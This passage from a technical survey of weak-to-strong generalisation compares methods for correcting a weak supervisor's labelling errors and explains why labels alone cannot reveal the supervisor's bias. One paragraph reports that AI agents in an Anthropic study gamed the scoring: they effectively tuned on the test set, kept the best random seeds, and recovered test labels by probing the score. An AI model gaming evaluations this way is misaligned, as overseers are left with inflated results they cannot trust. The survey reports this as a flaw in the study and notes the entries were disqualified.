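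In that setting, most of the benefit came from selecting confident examples. Replacing generalised cross-entropy with the ordinary loss lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point on any dataset, while retraining on all the examples lowered it by between 2.7 and 5.1 points. The confident examples included fewer from the minority, so selecting them brought the student's mix closer to the supervisor's. The loss itself contributed little here, which is consistent with Burns and colleagues' null result.

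The method doesn't require anyone to mark which images belong to the minority, so it can handle a cue that the designer hasn't named. But it doesn't show which labels are wrong or why they are wrong. It targets a mismatch between the two datasets, so a designer would also need some reason to suspect one.

### Predicting which labels to trust

Other methods use correct labels from a different dataset to decide when to rely on the supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the student to predict whether it knew the answer to a question. They took the correct labels from ARC, a set of science questions, and applied the predictor to other datasets. If the predicted chance that the student knew the answer was above 0.8, they trained it on its own answer. Otherwise they used the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

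The student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives its PGR with two supervisors.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
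| Qwen 1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method was best in every row, but much of its advantage may come from the extra training on ARC. With the larger supervisor, the average PGR was 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.52 for the selective method. A student that learned to predict its own knowledge, but still trained on every weak label, reached 0.42.

The predictor also transferred unevenly. After training on ARC, it had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ, another set of science questions, but only 0.48 on school mathematics problems, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

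*Trust Functions* uses a network that estimates, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct. The student then trains only on the labels rated most likely to be correct. In one test, the network learned from correct answers to one multiple-choice benchmark and selected weak labels on five others. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student averaged 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on the selected ones, and 81.2% after training on correct labels.

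The results that the paper calls near-lossless don't hold on every task. On chess puzzles, the same student reached 41.5% with selected labels and 54.5% with correct ones. The network also did worse when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Avoiding wrong labels doesn't explain all of the benefit either. On chess, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 39.9% after training on randomly chosen puzzles with the dataset's own labels. After training on an equal number of selected puzzles, it scored 44.1% with the supervisor's moves as labels and 43.6% with the dataset's labels, so most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles. The selection favoured easier puzzles, but training on puzzles of similar difficulty that weren't selected for correct labels didn't help the larger students.

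A human rater has no activations for a designer to read, so the network would need other evidence, such as the answer itself or how long the rater took. It would also need examples of the rater's mistakes. If the rater too easily believes false claims about history but the correct labels cover only arithmetic, the network may get no examples of those mistakes.

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, used agreement between supervisors instead. They trained a reward model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how changes to one gene affect another. Six automatic labellers judged each step, three by prompting the same large model in different ways and three by sampling continuations from smaller models. The researchers sorted the steps into four groups by whether the labellers agreed on the step itself and on similar steps. They then selected training examples about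 equally from all four groups.

The reward model trained on 100,000 selected examples chose answers with an F1 score of about 64.5% on a cell type absent from its training data, compared with 64.0% when it trained on all 351,000. When a different language model generated the reasoning, training on the full dataset gave slightly better results. Measuring agreement also cannot detect an error that all six labellers share. These labellers had a large advantage over a weak supervisor because they could use the correct final answer.

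### An explicit model of the supervisor's errors

All these methods discard, down-weight or replace some labels, but none of them estimates the supervisor's error channel. Anthropic's April 2026 study includes a method that does. In that study, Wen and colleagues had Claude agents develop weak-to-strong methods for choosing the better of two chat responses, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student.

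The researchers had tuned four earlier methods themselves: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting the student's knowledge without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23, while EM posterior, one of the agents' methods, reached 0.78. EM posterior is named after expectation-maximisation, the procedure Dawid and Skene used to estimate labellers' error rates.

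The method needs no correct labels for training and works as follows:

1. The student, before any fine-tuning, compares responses A and B under several prompts and in both orders. Three prompts, for example, give six comparisons. The difference between its log-probabilities for "A" and "B" in each comparison is called a margin. Together the margins give a prior π, the student's initial probability that A is better.
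2. Four features describe each pair: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, the standard deviation of the margins, and whether the average margin agrees with the weak label.
3. Two logistic models predict the supervisor's behaviour from these features. The true-positive rate, TPR = σ(a · features + a₀), is the probability that the supervisor chooses A when A is better. The false-positive rate, FPR = σ(b · features + b₀), is the probability that it chooses A when B is better.
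4. The method fits a, a₀, b and b₀ so that the supervisor's actual choices are as likely as possible. Under the model, the probability that it chooses A is π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.
5. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the weak label. If the supervisor chose A, the odds that A is better are π / (1 − π) multiplied by TPR / FPR. If it chose B, the multiplier is (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR).
6. The method adjusts how sharp these probabilities are, keeping uncertain ones soft, and fine-tunes the student on them. It then refits the channel using the trained student's predictions and recalculates the labels. It does this refitting twice.

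The final student makes its predictions alone, without the channel.

The table shows what happens in step 5 when the supervisor has chosen A. The student initially leans towards B on the pairs in the first two rows and favors neither on the pairs in the last two.

| Student's prior for A | TPR | FPR | New label: probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
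| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the supervisor is reliable enough on this kind of pair for its choice to override the student's. In the second, the supervisor chooses A almost as often when B is better as when A is better, so its choice is weak evidence and the new label favours B. The error model thus turns this pair into a training example for B, whereas distrusting the label could at most have removed the pair from the training data.

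The method doesn't require anyone to name the cue behind an error, but it depends on the student's prior to provide the information that correct labels would otherwise provide. If the prior is 0.5 for every pair, the predicted chance that the supervisor chooses A is the average of TPR and FPR. Rates of 0.9 and 0.2 then fit the supervisor's choices as well as rates of 0.6 and 0.5, although the first pair describes a useful supervisor and the second an almost useless one.

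That opinion can share the supervisor's bias. If both models rate the more confident-sounding response higher, their agreement gives the channel no signal that the supervisor's choice is an error. The four features don't include tone or length, so the channel can represent such a bias only through its effect on the models' confidence and agreement. The last feature is also odd for an error channel, because it is calculated from the weak label the channel is meant to predict.

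Three of the agents' other methods treated some weak labels as less reliable without modelling how the supervisor makes mistakes, and one of them still reached a PGR of 0.93. It looked for a direction in the student's activations that separates better from worse responses regardless of their order. It then gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with this direction, and continued training the student to make confident predictions that didn't depend on the order. Another method reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the weak labels that best fitted the structure of the student's internal representations. The third trained first on the supervisor's confident labels and then on all of them, and reached 0.68.

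These scores probably overestimate performance on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, or worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that exploited the setup. The gap between 0.23 and 0.78 is large, but it partly reflects a difference in how much searching went into each method.

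The production trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was a harder test. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a version of EM posterior. On a dataset of helpfulness preferences, the best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues blame the prior, saying that the base model's margins on the production comparisons were too weak to correct many labels. As the last two rows of the table show, when the student gives A and B equal probability, the new label always favours the supervisor's choice, provided that the supervisor is more likely to choose A when A is better than when B is. The method can then make labels less certain but cannot reverse them. Another of the agents' methods also relied heavily on the student's predictions before fine-tuning. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on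 mathematics but made results worse on coding, where those predictions were much poorer.

The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, rather than that the method cannot work at this scale. They had only asked the model to answer "A" or "B" in a single token, and had not tried letting it reason first or scoring each response by the probability the model assigns to that response.

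## Whether the bias must be known beforehand

A designer who cannot name the supervisor's bias might hope to learn it from his labels. A short argument says that labels alone are never enough:

1. Each label is the truth plus the supervisor's error.
2. Moving any part of the error over to the truth leaves every label unchanged.
3. The designer has only inputs and labels.
4. Different divisions into truth and error call for different corrections.

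It follows that the designer cannot work out which part of the labels to remove. If f is the truth about each input and e is the supervisor's error, the second premise says that for any function h of the input

f + e = (f + h) + (e − h)

Suppose a supervisor's log-odds of accepting an answer are 1.1 higher when it sounds confident. In this example, h is 1.1 for confident answers and 0 for the rest. The supervisor may be giving a bonus for tone, in which case the designer should subtract it. Or the writers may have sounded confident only when they knew the subject. Tone is then real evidence, the supervisor weighs it correctly, and subtracting 1.1 would make good labels worse. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more of them would not show which is right.

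The first premise is true by definition for scores and log-odds. For labels such as "correct", the same ambiguity appears in the probabilities. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a labeller chooses a label 70% of the time for a certain input. The label may always be right for that input, and the labeller may err 30% of the time. Or the label may be right with probability 0.7, and the labeller may miss it 10% of the time when it is right and choose it 23.3% of the time when it is wrong.

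The second premise is arithmetic, but it assumes that f + h is a possible truth and e − h a possible error. Someone who can rule out either can avoid the conclusion. The third premise fails if the designer has any other information, such as a few trusted labels. The fourth doesn't always hold either. In the calibration example, the main model gave the right verdicts for any tone-only probability between 0.8 and 0.98, so the designer didn't need the exact division.

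### Two worlds with the same labels

Li and Cai regard the shift by h as elementary and ask which of the missing information would change a decision. Their answer starts from what a supervisor is worth to a particular student. In their main case, a linear student with squared-error loss, the gain from training on a supervisor's labels (the supervisor's error minus the student's) is

gain = error that the student filters out − part of the truth that the student cannot represent

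Both terms are averages of squares. Weighting several supervisors by their accuracy can therefore be a serious mistake, because it may give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

The designer cannot use the labels to compute the gain, because the error depends on the truth. In Li and Cai's example, each input has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The truth is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other. The table gives the resulting average squared errors.

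| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student trained on an equal mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student trained on the best mixture | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Weight of supervisor 1 in the best mixture | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The inputs, the labels and every student the designer could train are the same in both worlds, but training on supervisor 1's labels does harm in the first and helps in the second. Without trusted labels, any method for judging whether it helps is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. An equal mixture loses 0.25 relative to the best mixture, and no method can guarantee a smaller expected loss in both worlds.

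### The price in trusted labels

The missing information is small, however. If two students make predictions s₁ and s₂, the difference between their errors is

average of s₁² − average of s₂² − 2 × average of f · (s₁ − s₂)

Only the last term depends on the truth. In the example, s₁ − s₂ = 4u, so the designer needs one number, the average of f · u, which is 0.5 in the first world and −0.5 in the second. With m supervisors, choosing the best mixture takes at most m − 1 such numbers, however many features the student has.

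The designer estimates the number by multiplying each trusted label by u and averaging the results. With n trusted labels, the standard error is 1/√n and the student's expected error is 2 + 1/n. The expected error is therefore lower than with the equal mixture when there are more than four trusted labels, and with 16 the estimate has the right sign about 98% of the time. Li and Cai prove more generally that the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is proportional to the number of unknowns divided by n, and that no method improves on this rate in the worst case.

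Deciding whether training on a mixture helps at all can take more labels, because halving the gain quadruples the number needed to detect it. In one simulation, judging every supervisor's gain correctly 90% of the time took 100 to 110 trusted labels when the gains all depended on the same unknown. When they depended on unrelated unknowns, it took 175 labels for 2 supervisors and 749 for 256.

These labels only set the weights. The best mixture still has an error of 2, half from v, which the student cannot represent, and half from z, which both supervisors include by mistake. Every mixture whose weights sum to one keeps z in full, so no choice of weights removes an error that the supervisors share. Li and Cai also tested the theory only on synthetic data.

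### Mixing two biased sources

In weak-to-strong training, the second source of information is usually the pretrained student rather than another supervisor. The student also has errors. If one source is too high by 2 and the other by 1, every weighted average of them is too high by at least 1. If their errors have opposite signs, one weighting cancels them, but finding it requires knowing the truth.

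*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* proves a result of this kind for a model that answers by mixing several "concepts", such as a desirable and an undesirable persona. The pretrained model can produce the right answers under each concept but mixes the concepts in the wrong proportions. The weak labels reflect the right proportions, but the supervisor answers poorly under each concept. Fitting one model to both sources therefore blends their errors. Having the pretrained model correct the weak labels helps more, but its original proportions still affect the result.

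The paper's ideal method does converge on the truth. It separates each source into its concepts, takes the answers from the pretrained model and the proportions from the weak labels, and matches the two sets. This works only if the concepts are distinguishable and the supervisor's version of each resembles its counterpart more than any other concept. The method requires knowing that the supervisor's errors have this structure, but not which concepts he gets wrong. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini as the student, the procedure transferred the desired persona without loss of accuracy.

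### Older versions of the argument

*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (Christiano, 2015) raises the problem for systems that infer what people want from what they do. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, such a system couldn't infer what the person wants, because the table includes the person's mistakes. Modeling the person more accurately only produces a better imitation, so a system needs a model of the mistakes to do better than the person. Christiano called that model "the main affair". He accepted that a simple error model may be good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city.

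One might hope that the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it isn't. They describe a person by a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Three absurd pairs fit any behaviour perfectly:

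- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what he does, and the planner is perfect.
- The person wants to avoid everything he does, and the planner always picks the worst action.

A short program can turn any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour into one of these absurd explanations, so none of them is much more complicated than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds almost no complexity, so a sensible reward and its opposite are about equally simple. In the proofs, simplicity means the length of the shortest program in a "reasonable" programming language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, but state this only as a conjecture.

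The first two absurd pairs have counterparts in weak-to-strong training. Ordinary training treats the supervisor's labels as entirely correct. When the supervisor is used as his own bias expert, training treats everything in the labels as error, so the student learns to give every class the same probability.

### What each reply requires

Each reply adds something that the labels lack. The table ranks the replies by how much the designer must know about the error, from most to least.

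| What the designer knows | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cue and its strength | Confident tone adds 1.1 to the log-odds | Other cues remain |
| The cue | Tone matters, by an unknown amount | The correction is too weak or too strong |
| The form of the error | The error is easier to learn than the task | The assumption is false, and the labels don't show it |
| Some correct answers | 500 checked answers | There are too few, or they miss the supervisor's errors |

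Knowing the cue is less than it seems. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied language models that compare pairs of answers and tend to prefer elaborate ones. The usual correction gives each answer a quality score θ and adds a bonus c for the cue x, so that the log-odds of preferring A are

θ(A) − θ(B) + c · (x(A) − x(B))

Replacing θ by θ + δx and c by c − δ, for any number δ, changes none of these log-odds. This is the earlier shift by h, applied to a named cue. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. In the proof, each answer has its own free quality score, but a strong student that can recognise the cue has much the same freedom.

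The correction's result therefore depends on its starting assumption that quality is unrelated to the cue. When the researchers built the answers to make this true, the correction found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers for five biased judges. As quality and elaboration became more correlated, the benefit shrank, and the correction became harmful at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. The over-correction for length in reward models has the same cause.

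Xu and colleagues found two ways to supply the missing information. One is to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, which measures the bonus the same way that equally good responses of different lengths do. The other is to use trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction. With ten or more labels per decision, this test never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, although their sample was small enough that the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6%.

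### Assuming a form for the error

Weak bias-only models, limited in data or capacity, depend on the assumption that the supervisor's error is easier to learn than the task. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't refute this assumption, because it is a claim about a particular supervisor and task, which is more specific than a general preference for simple explanations. The assumption can still be false, and it can't be tested using the supervisor's labels alone, because they fit equally well if the easily learned part is correct and the harder part is his mistake.

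Another possible assumption is that the supervisor is close to right. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in small simulated mazes in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Twelve artificial demonstrators moved towards rewards. Some had human-like biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and half had random noise in their choices. A neural network had to learn how each demonstrator planned and infer its goals at the same time. The researchers then measured how much reward an ideal planner would collect by following the inferred goals.

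When the network started out as an imitation of a perfect planner, it reached 86.4% of the maximum on average. Without that starting point, it reached only 2.6%, though it fitted the demonstrators' behaviour just as well and was better at predicting what most of them would do in new mazes. This is the clearest experimental example of the argument, because the network fitted the behaviour well but learned almost nothing about the goals.

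In weak-to-strong training, the student's pretrained knowledge can play a similar role. In the EM posterior method, for example, the student's prediction for each pair in effect determines h, so the method offers little protection against errors the student shares with the supervisor.

### Several supervisors

With several supervisors, the designer can assume that their errors are independent instead of relying on trusted labels. Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per input are enough to identify that input's error channel, and that two are not. The labels must be informative, and the labellers must have the same error rates and err independently given the truth. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) requires 2C − 1 labels per example for C classes, which is also three for two classes.

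*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a formula for two classes that shows how this works. Let μ be the share of answers that are true, C₁₂ the covariance between the first two raters' labels, and T the average product of all three raters' deviations from their own averages. Then

T² / (C₁₂ · C₁₃ · C₂₃) = 1 / (μ(1 − μ)) − 4

The left side comes from the labels and the right side depends only on μ. The right side has the same value for μ and 1 − μ, so the designer also has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

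Suppose half of a set of confident answers are true, and each of three raters accepts 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. If the raters err independently, T is 0 and the formula correctly gives μ = 0.5. Now suppose all three accept exactly the same answers. Each covariance is then 0.1875 and T is −0.094, so the left side is 1.33 and μ is 0.75. The method therefore estimates that 75% of the answers are true and that the raters make no mistakes.

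*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes the assumption slightly by requiring independence only given the observed features of the input. This helps if the designer has recorded the tone of each answer, which requires having already thought that tone might matter.

Another way to get three labels for an input is to combine its own label with those of its two nearest neighbours. Liu and colleagues report that, in earlier work, more than 99% of inputs had the same true label as both neighbours when the features came from a model trained on correct labels. With a model trained on noisy labels, the figure was mostly around 80%. The errors in the three labels are also often not independent, because a supervisor who is fooled by one answer will often be fooled by similar ones.

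Judges on real panels are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers label 1,000 MNLI pairs, and treated the majority verdict of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas less than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

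### Using a sample of correct answers

Correct answers are the only remedy that needs no prior theory of the error. Shah and colleagues also tested this remedy by giving the network 7,000 demonstrations with known goals, from which it learned how the demonstrator planned. The network then inferred the goals behind 1,000 other demonstrations and reached 89.5% of the maximum reward. Networks trained on simulated demonstrators instead reached 79.7% under the assumption that the real demonstrator was noisy but unbiased, and 67.0% under the assumption that it was perfect.

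The learned planner's flexibility sometimes made it perform worse. For a perfect demonstrator, it reached 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planning formula. The formula did better for all six noise-free demonstrators, including the biased ones, but fell below 50% for four of the six noisy ones. Making a roughly correct assumption about the bias can therefore work better than learning it, although a wrong assumption can work much worse.

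Seven known answers for every unknown one is generous. The demonstrator also had the same bias in every maze, but Shah and colleagues note that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

A weak supervisor may also be limited in how far it can reduce the need for trusted labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the judge evaluating a model is no more capable than the model, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The proof concerns evaluation rather than training, but a weak supervisor is also, by definition, no more capable than the model it supervises.

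Knowing the cue greatly reduces the number of trusted labels needed, as an extension of the two-world example shows. Suppose the designer suspects that z is a mistake. She can copy supervisor 1's labels, remove z, and treat the result as a third supervisor. She then has two numbers to estimate, and the student's expected error changes from 2 + 1/n to 1 + 2.25/n, which is lower once she has at least two trusted labels. If she suspects nothing in particular and the student has 1,000 such features, she can use the same averages to estimate all 1,000. The expected error is then about 1 + 1,250/n, so she needs more than 1,200 trusted labels to get any benefit. Regularisation would lower that number if most of the features were irrelevant, but that is also an assumption about the form of the error.

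The trusted labels also have to include the kinds of question that the supervisor gets wrong. If one kind makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, so randomly chosen labels can leave rare errors uncorrected, as Li and Cai show. The designer can avoid this by deliberately checking questions likely to fool him, but he needs some idea of his bias to choose them.
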